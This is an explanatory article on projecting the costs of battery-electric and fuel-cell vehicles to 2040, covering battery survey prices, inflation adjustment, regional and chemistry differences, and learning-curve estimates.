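# Projecting the costs of battery-electric and fuel-cell vehicles to 2040

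## What a vehicle cost projection is made of

A vehicle cost projection estimates what a given kind of car, truck or bus will cost to build, buy or run in some future year. Projections for electric vehicles usually compare two designs with a petrol or diesel vehicle that does the same job. A battery-electric vehicle (BEV) runs only on electricity stored in a battery, which the owner charges from an external supply. A fuel-cell vehicle (FCEV) also has an electric motor, but it makes its electricity on board from hydrogen. A few parts account for most of the cost difference between either design and a conventional vehicle, so most of the work in a projection is estimating how fast those parts will get cheaper.

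People commit money based on these projections long before anyone can check them. A regulator who requires manufacturers to sell electric trucks needs to estimate whether buyers will be able to afford them when the rule takes effect. *Evaluation of the Economics of Battery-Electric and Fuel Cell Trucks and Buses* (Burke, Miller and colleagues, 2022) projected costs to 2040 for public agencies and truck buyers while California was introducing such a mandate. Battery makers have to decide what to produce, and they can choose wrongly. By late 2026, LG Energy Solution, SK On, General Motors and Tesla had all cut their output of vehicle batteries and shifted towards stationary storage, where demand was stronger, according to *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (Kothari, 2026). Costs in 2040 matter to fleets well before then, because a bus that enters service in 2030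 and lasts 15 years will still be on the road, and the price of a new bus will affect its value.

### The parts, and the units that go with them

The expensive part of a battery-electric vehicle is the traction battery pack: the individual electrochemical cells plus their housing, cooling and electronics. Around it, as NREL's *All-Electric Vehicle Basics* shows, sit an electric motor, a controller that manages the flow of power to the motor, an onboard charger, a converter that supplies low voltage for the lights and other accessories, and a cooling system. (NREL is a US national laboratory.)

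A fuel-cell vehicle has nearly all of this except the charger, but it uses a smaller battery and adds a fuel-cell stack and a hydrogen tank. In the stack, hydrogen loses its electrons on one side of a membrane. The electrons flow through a circuit and power the motor, while the remaining protons cross the membrane and combine with oxygen from the air to form water, as IEEE's *Hydrogen Powered Vehicles* explains. The stack needs equipment to supply it with air and hydrogen and to keep it cool. Analysts price the stack and this equipment together as the fuel-cell system and count the tank separately. The small battery stores energy from braking and provides extra power when the car accelerates.

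*How Do Gasoline Cars Work?*, the US Department of Energy's parts list for a petrol car, includes an engine, a fuel-injection system and an exhaust. Battery-electric and fuel-cell vehicles have none of these, so a fair comparison subtracts the cost of those parts before adding the cost of the battery or fuel cell.

Batteries are priced per kilowatt-hour and fuel-cell systems per kilowatt. A kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy, which determines how far the vehicle can go, while a kilowatt is a rate of energy delivery, which determines how hard it can pull. The units differ because, as the Department of Energy (DOE) explains in *How Do Fuel Cell Electric Cars Work Using Hydrogen?*, a fuel-cell car's power depends on the size of its fuel cell and its stored energy on the size of its tank, whereas in a battery-electric car both depend on the battery. A battery large enough for a useful range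 can normally deliver plenty of power as well, so its energy capacity drives its cost.

A longer range requires a larger battery in a battery-electric truck, but mainly a larger hydrogen tank in a fuel-cell truck. DOE's *2025 Incremental Purchase Cost Methodology and Results for Clean Vehicles* (2025) includes a regional heavy truck with a 250-mile range and a long-haul truck with a 500-mile range. Between the two, the battery in the battery-electric version grows from 720 to 1,359 kWh, so its cost nearly doubles. In the fuel-cell version, the tank's capacity grows from 32.8 to 59.8 kg of hydrogen, while the fuel cell hardly changes (194 kW in the regional truck, 183 kW in the long-haul one). DOE sizes the small battery in a fuel-cell vehicle by the power it must supply, so a price per kilowatt-hour taken from a battery-electric car is a poor guide to its cost.

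### From factory output to cost per mile

Nearly every study follows the same steps, whatever software it uses. It estimates what each component costs from cumulative production, and uses a vehicle design to determine how much of each component the vehicle needs. It then applies a mark-up to get the purchase price, and uses assumptions about energy and use to calculate the cost of ownership from that price.

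The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost of a unit falls each time the total quantity ever produced doubles. For example, if a car's 75 kWh battery pack costs $100 per kWh today and the learning rate is 20%, the pack will cost $80 per kWh once the world has made twice as many batteries as it has so far.

The date of the doubling comes from a separate forecast of sales, and sales depend partly on the price the analyst is trying to predict. Burke and colleagues faced this problem with fuel cells. The DOE-funded studies they drew on gave costs at various production volumes, and assigning a year to each volume meant judging how many fuel-cell trucks people would buy.

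The next step is to design the vehicle, because the size of its battery determines how much a fall in the cost per kWh saves. Burke and colleagues call this step a "paper design", in which the analyst fixes the class of vehicle, its range and its power, then works out the components it needs. DOE does it with Autonomie, a simulation model run by Argonne National Laboratory. A bigger battery makes the car heavier, and a heavier car needs more energy to cover the same distance, so the model repeats the calculation until weight, range and performance are consistent. For a 300-mile range, the result is a battery of 72 kWh for a compact car, 77 kWh for a midsize car and 120 kWh for a pickup. A fall of $20 per kWh would save $1,500 on a 75 kWh battery and $2,400 on the pickup's.

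The $1,500 is a saving to the carmaker. DOE approximates the retail price by multiplying manufacturing cost by a factor that covers indirect costs and profit. The factor is 1.5 for light-duty vehicles (cars, SUVs and pickups), so the buyer would save $2,250. It is 1.2 for most heavier classes, so the same $1,500 would lower the price of a truck in those classes by $1,800.

The last step is to calculate the cost of ownership. Argonne National Laboratory's *Comprehensive Total Cost of Ownership Quantification for Vehicles with Different Size Classes* (2021) adds up the vehicle, financing, fuel, insurance, maintenance, repair, and taxes and fees. For commercial vehicles it also counts labour and the payload that a heavy battery displaces. If the car in the example covers 12,000 miles a year for 15 years, the $2,250 comes to 1.25 cents a mile before any discounting. The real effect is probably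 a little larger, since Argonne found that financing, taxes, insurance and repair all scale with the vehicle's price, so an error in the battery figure changes those costs too.

The calculation for a fuel-cell car is the same, but uses dollars per kW. DOE's midsize fuel-cell car has a 98 kW system, so a change of $10 per kW changes the system's cost by $980 and the car's retail price by $1,470. The car's hydrogen tank, which holds 4.8 kg, needs a separate cost projection.

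Burke and colleagues point out that a battery projection gives the year when a battery maker can reach a certain cost, and that a vehicle maker may then need three to five years to design the battery into a vehicle. If so, a truck sold in 2040 could reflect the battery costs projected for 2035 to 2037.

### Whose cost, and whose price

Writers on the subject use "cost" for four different quantities. Manufacturing cost is what a firm spends to make something. Component price is what a vehicle maker pays a supplier, including the supplier's margin. Vehicle price is what the buyer pays, and ownership cost is what the buyer spends over the whole period of ownership, minus the vehicle's resale price. These are easy to confuse because the price one firm charges is a cost to the firm that buys from it. For example, DOE cites an Argonne analysis of manufacturing costs for its car battery figure of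 $128–133 per kWh, but describes the figure as an average price that carmakers can currently get.

The distinction matters because prices can change, for example through tariffs, while manufacturing costs stay the same. The best-known battery series, an annual survey by the research firm BloombergNEF, records prices. Its prices cover cells, modules and the finished pack, and Kothari notes that they also include transport and tariffs. In 2026 the average North American price rose 16%, which Kothari attributes to tariffs and more local production.

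Battery prices can also fall because producers accept thinner margins, and some commentators give this explanation every year. BloombergNEF (2025) replied that margins had dipped slightly in the first half of 2025, but not by enough to explain the whole drop in prices. That seems reasonable, but it means that part of the drop did not come from learning. A learning curve fitted to these prices therefore also reflects changes in margins and taxes.

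Mark-ups also deserve suspicion. Burke and colleagues multiply the price of a bought-in component by an integration factor to cover the work of building it into the vehicle. The factor is 1.3 in the early years and falls to 1.1 in 2040 in their text, but it falls from 1.5 to 1.4 in their battery table. The same base-case battery price of $70 per kWh in 2040 therefore becomes either $77 or $98 once the battery is installed, a difference of $10,500 for the 500 kWh pack of a short-haul truck.

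Cell prices and pack prices are also easy to confuse. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) gives BloombergNEF's averages for battery-electric vehicles as $78 per kWh for cells and $104 per kWh for packs. Using the cell price instead of the pack price for the 75 kWh car would understate its cost by $1,950 before any mark-up.

### Real and nominal dollars

Nominal dollars are the sums people pay in a given year. Real dollars remove inflation by restating every price in the dollars of one chosen year. Long projections nearly always use real dollars, and the choice of year matters more than it seems.

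BloombergNEF restates its past battery prices in current money with each survey, so figures published in different years can't be compared directly. In December 2025, BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) put the average pack at $108 per kWh and the average pack for battery-electric vehicles at $99. A year later the figures were $117 and $104. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the restated 2025 average as $111, and Joule Post calculates about $102 for vehicle packs. The real rises were therefore 5% and 2%, not the 8% and 5% implied by the original figures.

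When prices are falling, the same mistake hides part of the fall. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) reports $115 from the 2024 survey and $108 from the 2025 one. The true drop was 8%, as in the title, but comparing these two figures gives only 6%. An analyst who calculates a learning rate from each year's headline number will get one that is too low.

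The gap between constant-dollar and current-dollar prices widens over time. With inflation at 2% a year, a battery that costs $60 per kWh in 2026 dollars would be priced at about $79 per kWh in 2040. For the 75 kWh car, the same forecast would differ by about $1,400 depending on which dollars it uses. Combining sources makes it easy to confuse the two, since not every series adjusts for inflation. Our World in Data's *Lithium-ion battery cell price* (2025), for instance, uses current dollars.

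To add up costs that fall in different years, an analyst discounts the later ones. Real costs require a real discount rate, meaning the rate above inflation. Argonne uses 1.2% for households and 3% for businesses. Discounting real costs at an ordinary quoted interest rate would remove inflation twice, making future fuel and repairs look too cheap.

### Projections, targets and scenarios

A projection states what will probably happen if certain conditions hold, while a target is what somebody is trying to achieve. DOE's 2025 report gives a target alongside its estimate of current costs. The research DOE funds aims to get car battery packs below $75 per kWh, compared with the $128–133 the report used for vehicles on sale at the time. At $75 per kWh, the battery in DOE's midsize car would cost $5,775 instead of $9,929, but nobody has yet shown that this will happen by any particular year. Tables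 of forecasts sometimes include targets without labelling them as such.

A projection includes the conditions attached to it as well as the number. EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reported an expected average of $105 per kWh for 2026, when Chinese overcapacity and the spread of cheaper lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries were pushing prices down. Then demand for stationary storage exceeded expectations, LFP supply tightened, and governments introduced new taxes and tariffs. The average came to $117 instead. Assuming the forecast was in 2025 dollars, like the survey it came from, it equals about $108 in 2026 dollars, so it was too low by about $9, or 8%, within a single year. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery supply chain research, told Kothari that such shocks typically don't change the path over five or ten years. She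 may well be right, but BloombergNEF has an obvious reason to take that view after its forecast was wrong.

A scenario is a calculation of what follows from a set of assumptions, without an estimate of how likely the result is. Studies usually offer several. Burke and colleagues use low, base and high cases for battery costs and say they have "no way to estimate the actual probability" of any of them. Readers therefore can't treat the low and high cases as the ends of a likely range, even if they look like one on a chart. The gap between these cases also shrinks from $50 per kWh in 2030 ($75 to $125) to $10 in 2040 ($65 to $75), although the more distant year should be harder to predict.

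## Choosing the starting battery price

A projection that lowers battery prices by a percentage preserves any error in its starting price. For example, a projection that halves prices in real terms by 2040 gives $44 per kWh if it starts from the average Chinese pack price in 2026 ($88), and $72.50 if it starts from the North American average ($145). For a 75 kWh car, the difference is about $2,100, or $3,200 after DOE's retail factor of 1.5. Both starting prices come from the same survey and neither is a mistake, but they average different packs sold to different buyers.

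### The 2026 survey

BloombergNEF published that survey on 1 December 2026. The average lithium-ion pack cost $117 per kWh, up 5% in real terms from the previous year, although the firm had expected a fall. The only other annual rise since the series began in 2010 was in 2022, when raw material costs spiked, according to Joule Post. The 2026 average was still 92% below the 2010 level, according to EconoTimes.

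| US$ per kWh | 2025, as first published | 2025, in 2026 dollars | 2026 | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All packs | 108 | 111 | 117 | +5% |
| Battery-electric vehicle packs | 99 | 102 | 104 | +2% |
| Stationary storage racks | 70 | 72 | 89 | +23% |
| China, average pack | 84 | 86 | 88 | +2% |
| Europe, average pack | 131 | 135 | 130 | −4% |
| North America, average pack | 121 | 125 | 145 | +16% |
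| India, average pack | – | 117 | 121 | +3% |
| Buses and commercial vehicles, China | – | – | 107 | – |
| Buses and commercial vehicles, elsewhere | – | – | 207 | – |

The first column comes from BloombergNEF, which gave prices in Europe and North America as percentages above China's. Joule Post calculated most of the second column from the stated changes, and the bus and commercial vehicle prices come from Kothari.

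Storage pushed the average up. Storage rack prices fell 45% in 2025 and then rose 23% in 2026, while vehicle pack prices hardly changed in either year. The overall average is therefore a poor starting point for a car, because it can jump for reasons largely unrelated to cars. It is also too high. At $117, it exceeds both the battery-electric vehicle price and the storage price, so smaller, more expensive segments such as plug-in hybrids and buses must be raising it.

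### How BloombergNEF builds the average

The 2025 edition of the survey used 320 data points from cars, buses, commercial vehicles, two- and three-wheelers and stationary storage, according to DieselNet's *BNEF* (2025). A vehicle pack consists of the cells, module housing, battery management system, wiring, pack housing and thermal management. A storage price covers only the rack, which consists of the stacked cells or modules with their management system, wiring and housing.

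BloombergNEF weights each price by the battery capacity sold at that price, so large buyers dominate the average. In *A Behind the Scenes Take on Lithium-ion Battery Prices*, Goldie-Scot, then BloombergNEF's head of energy storage, says Tesla's prices had an important effect on the average in the 2018 survey because of the volumes the company shipped. Companies in the middle of buying batteries often complained that they could not get the published price, and Goldie-Scot replied that they lacked the bargaining power of a Volkswagen or a Nissan. For the same reason, a projection for a small truck maker should probably start above the average.

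The prices are in constant dollars, which 陆 (2026) confirms for the 2026 edition in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*. Inflation alone seems to explain why the 2025 average rises from $108 to $111. Every 2025 price in the table rises by about 3% between the first two columns, allowing for rounding, and new data is unlikely to have changed the prices of Chinese packs, European packs and storage racks by the same proportion.

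### Cell or pack

In 2026, cells for battery-electric vehicles averaged $78 per kWh and packs averaged $104, leaving $26 for everything around the cells. A year earlier, McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* gave the cell price as $79, or about $81 in 2026 dollars. Cells therefore became slightly cheaper in 2026 while packs became more expensive, and the non-cell part of the pack price rose from about $21 to $26.

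An analyst might start from the pack price because a carmaker has to pay for the whole pack. Another option is to start from the cell price, which depends on materials and factory output. A learning curve is meant to capture these effects, whereas the costs of housings and cooling systems may change differently and need a separate forecast. If a $104 pack contains $78 of cells and $26 of other parts, halving only the cell price lowers the pack price to $65, while halving the whole pack price lowers it to $52. The boundary between cell and pack is also shifting, because some manufacturers now build cells directly into the pack without modules.

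In 2026, a car battery price of $58 to $80 per kWh is almost certainly a cell price mistaken for a pack price, at least outside China. Goldie-Scot found the same confusion among people who told BloombergNEF that its average was too high.

### Chemistry

LFP packs averaged $88 per kWh in 2026, and their cells $58. BloombergNEF's 2025 averages were $81 for LFP packs and $128 for packs using lithium nickel manganese cobalt oxide (NMC), which stores more energy per kilogram. These averages cover all uses, so they overstate LFP's price advantage in vehicles. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that roughly 40% of all LFP batteries in 2025 went to stationary storage. IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) attributes part of the LFP discount to storage buyers' lower demands on energy density.

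A rough calculation can remove storage batteries from the LFP average. If 40% of LFP packs sold at the 2025 storage price of $70 and the average for all LFP packs was $81, the rest must have averaged about $88. The same calculation for 2026 gives $87, assuming the same share. LFP packs for vehicles therefore probably didn't get more expensive in 2026, although the average for all LFP packs rose by about 6% in real terms.

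LFP is now the natural choice for a cheap car with a moderate range. NMC still suits vehicles that need a long range or have little room, since an LFP pack stores about one-fifth less energy per kilogram and one-third less per litre, according to IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2025* (2025). Drivers recover part of that difference because they can charge LFP batteries fully without much degradation, while they typically stop charging NMC batteries at 80% to preserve their life.

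The price and the vehicle design have to be based on the same battery chemistry. A study that combines an LFP price with the weight of an NMC pack describes a battery that nobody sells. Using the global average price for electric-vehicle batteries can cause a similar mismatch, because LFP made up over 55% of the world's electric-vehicle batteries in 2025 but less than 10% of those in the United States. Starting an American projection from the global average of $104 therefore assumes a switch to LFP that American carmakers haven't made.

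### Region

According to the IEA, Chinese battery packs were 20% cheaper than North American packs and 25% cheaper than European packs in 2022. By 2025, they were 30% and 35% cheaper. In 2026, the gap with North America widened to 39%, while the gap with Europe narrowed to 32% as suppliers competed harder there and buyers got better access to Chinese batteries.

A Chinese starting price reflects what efficient factories already achieve, and China makes over 80% of the world's batteries. If other regions catch up by 2040, the Chinese price may be the better guide even for them. But catching up is slow, which favors using a regional price. Without subsidies, production in Europe and the United States costs as much as 50% more than in China, and most new factories can take more than five years to get close to their planned output. A sensible compromise is to start from the regional price and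 state how much of the gap will close, and by when. Applying the same percentage fall to every region implicitly assumes that the percentage gap won't close at all.

Regional and chemistry discounts overlap, because China's average price is low partly as a result of how much LFP its manufacturers sell. Multiplying the $88 average for LFP packs by the ratio of China's average price to the world average (88/117, or 0.75) gives $66 for a Chinese LFP pack, which is too low because it subtracts much of the LFP discount twice. The North American price of $145 already includes tariffs, so adding a tariff would count it twice and make the estimate too high.

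### Application

Two batteries with the same chemistry can have very different prices per kWh. In 2024 a 20 kWh pack for a plug-in hybrid cost about as much as a 65 kWh pack for a battery-electric car, so its price per kWh was more than three times as high. According to the IEA, this is because the management system and similar parts cost much the same in a small pack, but that cost is spread over fewer cells, and because each cell has to deliver more power, which requires thinner electrodes and reduces the energy it stores. Both reasons also apply to the small battery in a fuel-cell car, so the plug-in hybrid price per kWh is a better, though still crude, estimate for it than $104.

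By this logic, truck batteries should cost less per kWh than car batteries because they are larger. In China in 2024 they did, though only slightly. Truck makers elsewhere paid more than double the Chinese price, which the IEA attributes to much less mature markets. The 2026 survey, which combines buses with commercial vehicles, shows nearly the same ratio, at $207 per kWh outside China and $107 in China.

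For a 500 kWh truck outside China, the pack costs $103,500 at $207 per kWh and $52,000 at $104 per kWh, the average price for battery-electric vehicles. If prices halve by 2040, the two estimates still differ by nearly $26,000. The higher price is right for a truck on sale today, but it is a doubtful basis for 2040 because Chinese prices show that truck batteries are not inherently twice as expensive. Analysts who start at $207 should therefore let the premium shrink as truck sales grow, and those who start at $104 should explain why the premium has disappeared.

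Stationary storage batteries have the lowest prices, but those prices are a poor basis for a vehicle because a storage rack doesn't have to survive on the road or fit under a car floor. McKerracher reports packs at $50 per kWh in 2025 and cells at $36, all of them LFP batteries for stationary storage. "Storage" can also mean a complete system. Joule Post puts a Tesla Megapack 3 at about $278 per kWh before installation, more than three times the price of the average rack, because it includes an inverter, cooling and controls.

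### Price or manufacturing cost

Goldie-Scot explained that BloombergNEF has used price as a proxy for cost because battery makers disclose little about their margins. A survey price is suited to projecting what carmakers will pay, and a manufacturing cost to separating technical progress from market conditions. Analysts who start from a manufacturing cost must add the supplier's margin before treating it as a price, but a survey price already includes that margin.

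Battery prices can fall below the full cost of production when factories sit idle, since a maker with spare capacity may accept any price that covers its materials and labour. World manufacturing capacity passed 4 TWh a year by the end of 2025. Electric vehicles used 1.2 TWh of batteries that year, more than 70% of the total, so capacity was at least 2.3 times demand. Batteries International's *Lithium battery packs to breach $100 per kWh* (2026) cites a higher estimate from the Volta Foundation, an industry group, that Chinese firms' capacity alone was four times current demand. Nameplate capacity overstates what factories can produce, especially new ones, but there was also a surplus in the actual output of storage cells. China made an estimated 557 GWh of them in 2025, over twice what the world installed.

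The evidence on whether this has pushed prices below sustainable cost differs by firm. CATL, the world's largest battery maker, had an operating margin of 18% in 2025, up from 10–15% in earlier years. SK On reported recurring losses. LG Energy Solution earned more than $400 million before interest and taxes in 2024, but would have lost about $650 million without American tax credits. Many leading suppliers of cathode material have lost money since 2023, and the IEA doubts that this can last. CATL's profit shows that an efficient producer can make money at current prices, though perhaps only while its suppliers absorb losses.

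Any correction for unsustainably low prices would be fairly small. Cathode material makes up 25–30% of the production cost of an LFP cell, so a 20% rise in its price would add about $3 to a $58 cell. If a cell maker that now breaks even needed a 10% margin, that would add about $6 more. An analyst could reasonably test a starting price $10 higher. That increase matters, but it is much smaller than the $57 price difference between Chinese and North American packs.

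CATL and EVE Energy led a round of price increases for storage cells in September 2026 (Xiao, 2026, *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes*). BloombergNEF attributes the 2026 rise in storage prices to strong Chinese demand, tight LFP supply and higher material costs, so the rise isn't clear evidence that suppliers have recovered their margins.

### Dollar year

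Using 2026 dollars makes a projection easy to compare with current vehicle prices. An older base year may be more convenient if the other inputs, such as a study of fuel-cell costs, already use it. Either works if every price in the calculation uses the same one. The headline prices from successive surveys don't:

| Survey year | Headline price, US$ per kWh | Approximate price in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
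| 2018 | 176 | 225 |
| 2023 | 139 | 150 |
| 2024 | 115 | 120 |
| 2025 | 108 | 111 |
| 2026 | 117 | 117 |

The right-hand column works backwards from 2026 using the yearly changes BloombergNEF announced with each survey, including the 20% drop that Energy-Storage.news reports for 2024. The 2018 value instead combines the 2010 price of $1,474 in the 2025 edition with Goldie-Scot's statement that prices fell 85% between 2010 and 2018. Rounding makes the older values uncertain by several dollars.

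Headline battery pack prices fell 34% between 2018 and 2026, but in constant dollars they fell by nearly half. Readers can spot this kind of mismatch when the change between two headline prices differs from the change the publisher announced.

### Other public series

Several other organisations publish battery prices, but fewer are independent of BloombergNEF than it seems. IEA's *Average lithium-ion battery pack price per watt-hour index by region, 2022-2025* gives an index rather than dollar prices, so it can't supply a starting price. It also can't independently confirm BloombergNEF's regional price gaps. *Global battery market entering new phase with high demand, low prices* notes that the IEA cited BloombergNEF's estimates for its earlier regional comparison. The 2025 figures also match, since premiums over Chinese prices of 44% in North America and 56% in Europe are equivalent to Chinese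 discounts of 31% and 36%.

Our World in Data's *Price of lithium-ion battery cells* covers 1991 to 2024 in constant 2024 dollars. Rupert Way compiled it from academic work by Ziegler and Trancik, BloombergNEF and the consultancy Avicenne Energy. The long series is useful for studying how prices fall, but it covers only cells, so a starting battery price based on it must add the cost of the rest of the pack.

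Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, a commodity price reporting firm, offers a more independent check. Its *Battery Cell Prices* describes a method that gives priority to confirmed trades and separates cells by format, chemistry and region. Companies use the prices to settle supply contracts. Our World in Data's *Lithium-ion battery cell prices by chemistry* shows part of this series for free. These are also cell prices, but in current dollars, so an analyst has to adjust for inflation and add the cost of the rest of the pack before comparing them with BloombergNEF's $104.

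A figure's label can change when another publication repeats it. The Batteries International article gives about $84 per kWh as the cost of an LFP pack in China, down 13%, with American packs 44% more expensive and European packs 56% more expensive. BloombergNEF had published the same numbers a few weeks earlier, but its $84 was the average for all Chinese packs, whatever their chemistry.

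## Fitting a learning curve to battery prices

Many battery projections use Wright's law to estimate how the price will fall from its starting value. The law assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, with each doubling of cumulative production. Published estimates of this rate for lithium-ion cells range from 14% to 30%. The projected 2040 price at a 30% rate is a little over half the price at a 14% rate.

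### The formula

Wright's law is the equation

Y = aXᵇ

where Y is the cost of a unit, X is the number of units ever produced, a is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number. For batteries the unit is usually a kilowatt-hour. The equation isn't specific to batteries, and *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to parts of fusion plants.

When cumulative production doubles, the cost goes from aXᵇ to a(2X)ᵇ. The new cost is 2ᵇ times the old one, whatever a and X are, so the learning rate is 1 − 2ᵇ. If b is −0.32, for example, 2ᵇ is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20%. Learning rates of 14% and 30% correspond to exponents of −0.22 and −0.51.

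Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope b:

log Y = log a + b log X

An analyst can plot the logarithm of price against the logarithm of cumulative production, fit a line by ordinary regression and convert its slope into a learning rate. Suppose the price falls from $400 to $100 per kWh while cumulative production grows from 100 to 10,000 GWh. The base-10 logarithm of price falls by 0.60 and that of production rises by 2, so the slope is −0.30 and the learning rate is 19%.

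A projection multiplies today's price by (1 − learning rate)ⁿ, where n is the number of doublings in cumulative production still to come, so it doesn't require the cost of the first unit.

### Ziegler and Trancik's estimates

In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2021) investigated why published learning rates differed so much. They collected 25 series of lithium-ion cell prices and costs, traced the figures to their original sources where they could, and converted them to 2018 dollars per kWh. They then combined the most reliable series into one for cylindrical cells and one for all cells, leaving out any that repeated another. They also built matching series for market size.

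They found that between 1992 and 2016, each time the cumulative market doubled, the price of all cells fell by 20% and the price of cylindrical cells by 24%. Both prices fell by about 13% a year.

These rates do not account for cells also becoming more compact. The best commercial cells stored about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 and over 700 in 2018, a valuable improvement for phones and cars. To include this improvement, Ziegler and Trancik repeated the analysis using the price per kWh divided by the energy stored per litre. The learning rates rose to 27% for all cells and 31% for cylindrical ones, and the yearly rate of decline rose to 17%.

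The calculation assumes that energy capacity and energy density deserve equal weight. The higher rates don't belong in a projection of dollars per kWh, because they count a reduction in battery size as a reduction in price. But they suggest that cell makers put some effort into compactness that they could have put into lowering prices. If so, batteries for stationary storage, where size matters less, could get cheaper faster than car batteries.

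### Why the choice of data matters

Fitting each price series separately gave yearly falls from 4.8% to 23%. Some series covered only cylindrical cells, which cost less per kWh than other shapes. Japanese government data showed the price of car cells dropping steeply between 2012 and 2015 and then levelling off, so a short series of car cells can give an extreme result.

The estimated learning rate depends on the period chosen, even when the data stay the same. Ziegler and Trancik calculated a rate for every interval of seven years or more between 1991 and 2016. Taken together, their results for all cells and for cylindrical cells covered nearly the whole range of previously published rates. Estimates from longer intervals agreed more closely. The average rate showed no clear trend over time, so there was no sign that learning was slowing.

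Some earlier researchers had also compared the price of cylindrical cells with the market for all cells. The learning rate depends on which market the analyst uses, and on whether the analyst counts cells or kilowatt-hours:

| Price series | Measure of cumulative market | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cylindrical cells | Number of cylindrical cells | 24.0% |
| Cylindrical cells | Number of all cells | 21.7% |
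| Cylindrical cells | Energy capacity of all cells | 20.1% |
| All cells | Number of all cells | 20.4% |
| All cells | Energy capacity of all cells | 18.9% |

The well-known 20% learning rate is based on the number of cells produced. Demand forecasts are nearly always in kilowatt-hours, so the rate to use with them is the one based on kilowatt-hours, which is 18.9%. Its statistical error is about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between data sets.

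Small differences in these rates can move a forecast by nearly two decades. The 2020 preprint of Ziegler and Trancik's *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* extended the price trends from earlier studies to estimate when cells would reach $75 per kWh. The estimates ranged from 2009, which had already passed, to 2027.

### Newer estimates

The most recent published rate is close to the older ones. *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports an Our World in Data analysis that found prices fell by an average of 19% per doubling from 1998 to 2024. This doesn't independently confirm the older rates, because the Our World in Data series is partly based on Ziegler and Trancik's data.

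A rough calculation can bring this up to date. In 2026 dollars, BloombergNEF's average pack price fell from about $225 in 2018 to $111 in 2025, while cumulative production grew about ninefold, by the estimate explained below. Those changes give a learning rate of about 20%. Ending the calculation in 2026, when the price rose to $117, gives about 17%. One year of rising prices therefore lowers the estimate by three percentage points, which is a good reason not to fit a curve to a short period.

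Some studies use much lower rates. *Systemic Decarbonization of Road Freight Transport* (2024), a truck cost study, uses about 8% for batteries, which it derives from a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation. Anyone using such a figure should check whether it applies per doubling or per year. At 8% per doubling, a $104 pack would cost $81 after three doublings, whereas at 8% per year it would cost $32 by 2040.

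### Three doublings

After three doublings of cumulative production, the 2026 average of $104 per kWh for battery-electric vehicle packs would fall to:

- at 14%: $104 × 0.86³ = $66
- at 20%: $104 × 0.80³ = $53
- at 30%: $104 × 0.70³ = $36

For a car with a 75 kWh battery, the difference between the highest and lowest of these prices is about $2,300 before any mark-up.

These learning rates are for cells, but $104 is the price of a whole pack. If the 20% rate applies only to the $78 of cells and the other parts stay at $26, the pack costs $66, the same as the 14% rate gives for the whole pack. The other parts will probably get somewhat cheaper, so the pack should cost between $53 and $66 if the 20% rate holds.

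### How many doublings remain before 2040

Adding up yearly figures gives an estimate of cumulative production to date. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Global lithium ion battery demand rose 29% in 2025* puts demand that year at 1.59 TWh, which implies 1.23 TWh in 2024. That agrees with the IEA's 2024 figure of over 950 GWh for electric vehicles, reported in Argus Media's *Global battery demand rises close to 1TWh in 2024*, because vehicles made up almost 80% of total demand.

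The IEA (2026) reports that deployment in 2025 was six times that of 2020, so demand in 2020 was about 0.27 TWh. Our World in Data's *The price of batteries has declined by 97%* gives 78 GWh for 2016. This appears to be the market size for that year alone, although the article describes it as cumulative capacity.

Filling the gaps with steady growth, and allowing 0.3 TWh for everything before 2016, gives about 5.7 TWh by the end of 2025. If demand grew by 20% in 2026, the total is now about 7.6 TWh. This estimate could be far from the true total. McKinsey's *Amped up battery demand* gives 1.97 TWh for 2025, almost a quarter more than Benchmark's figure. If all the past figures were too low by that much, there would be about a quarter of a doubling less to come by 2040.

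The IEA expects electric vehicles to use almost 3 TWh of batteries in 2030. By 2035 it expects about 4 TWh under current policies and almost 5 TWh under announced policies. If vehicles keep their share of about 75% of battery demand, total demand will be 4 TWh in 2030, close to McKinsey's 3.9 TWh, and 5.3 to 6.7 TWh in 2035. The IEA's forecast ends in 2035, so the table extends the lower case by holding demand flat and the higher case by adding the same amount each year as before.

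| Year | Demand in the year, TWh | Cumulative production, TWh | Doublings since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.27 | 1.1 | – |
| 2025 | 1.6 | 5.7 | – |
| 2026 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 2030 | 4.0 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 2035 | 5.3–6.7 | 44–48 | 2.5–2.7 |
| 2040 | 5.3–9.4 | 70–90 | 3.2–3.6 |

The share for uses other than vehicles looks about right. *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026* (Colthorpe, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF forecast of 3.1 TW of storage worldwide by 2036. That figure is for power, but if the batteries can run for three hours at full power, they would store about 9 TWh. The table implies 10 to 12 TWh for all uses except vehicles, including phones and laptops, between 2027 and 2036.

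Three to three and a half doublings is therefore a reasonable assumption, and the number is less sensitive to demand than one might expect. If demand never rose above its 2026 level, there would still be 2.2 doublings by 2040. If vehicle demand instead reached 9 TWh in 2035, as in the IEA's net zero scenario, and then stayed level, there would be about four. The resulting pack prices, in dollars per kWh, are:

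| Learning rate | 2.2 doublings | 3 doublings | 3.5 doublings | 4 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 75 | 66 | 61 | 57 |
| 20% | 64 | 53 | 48 | 43 |
| 30% | 47 | 36 | 30 | 25 |

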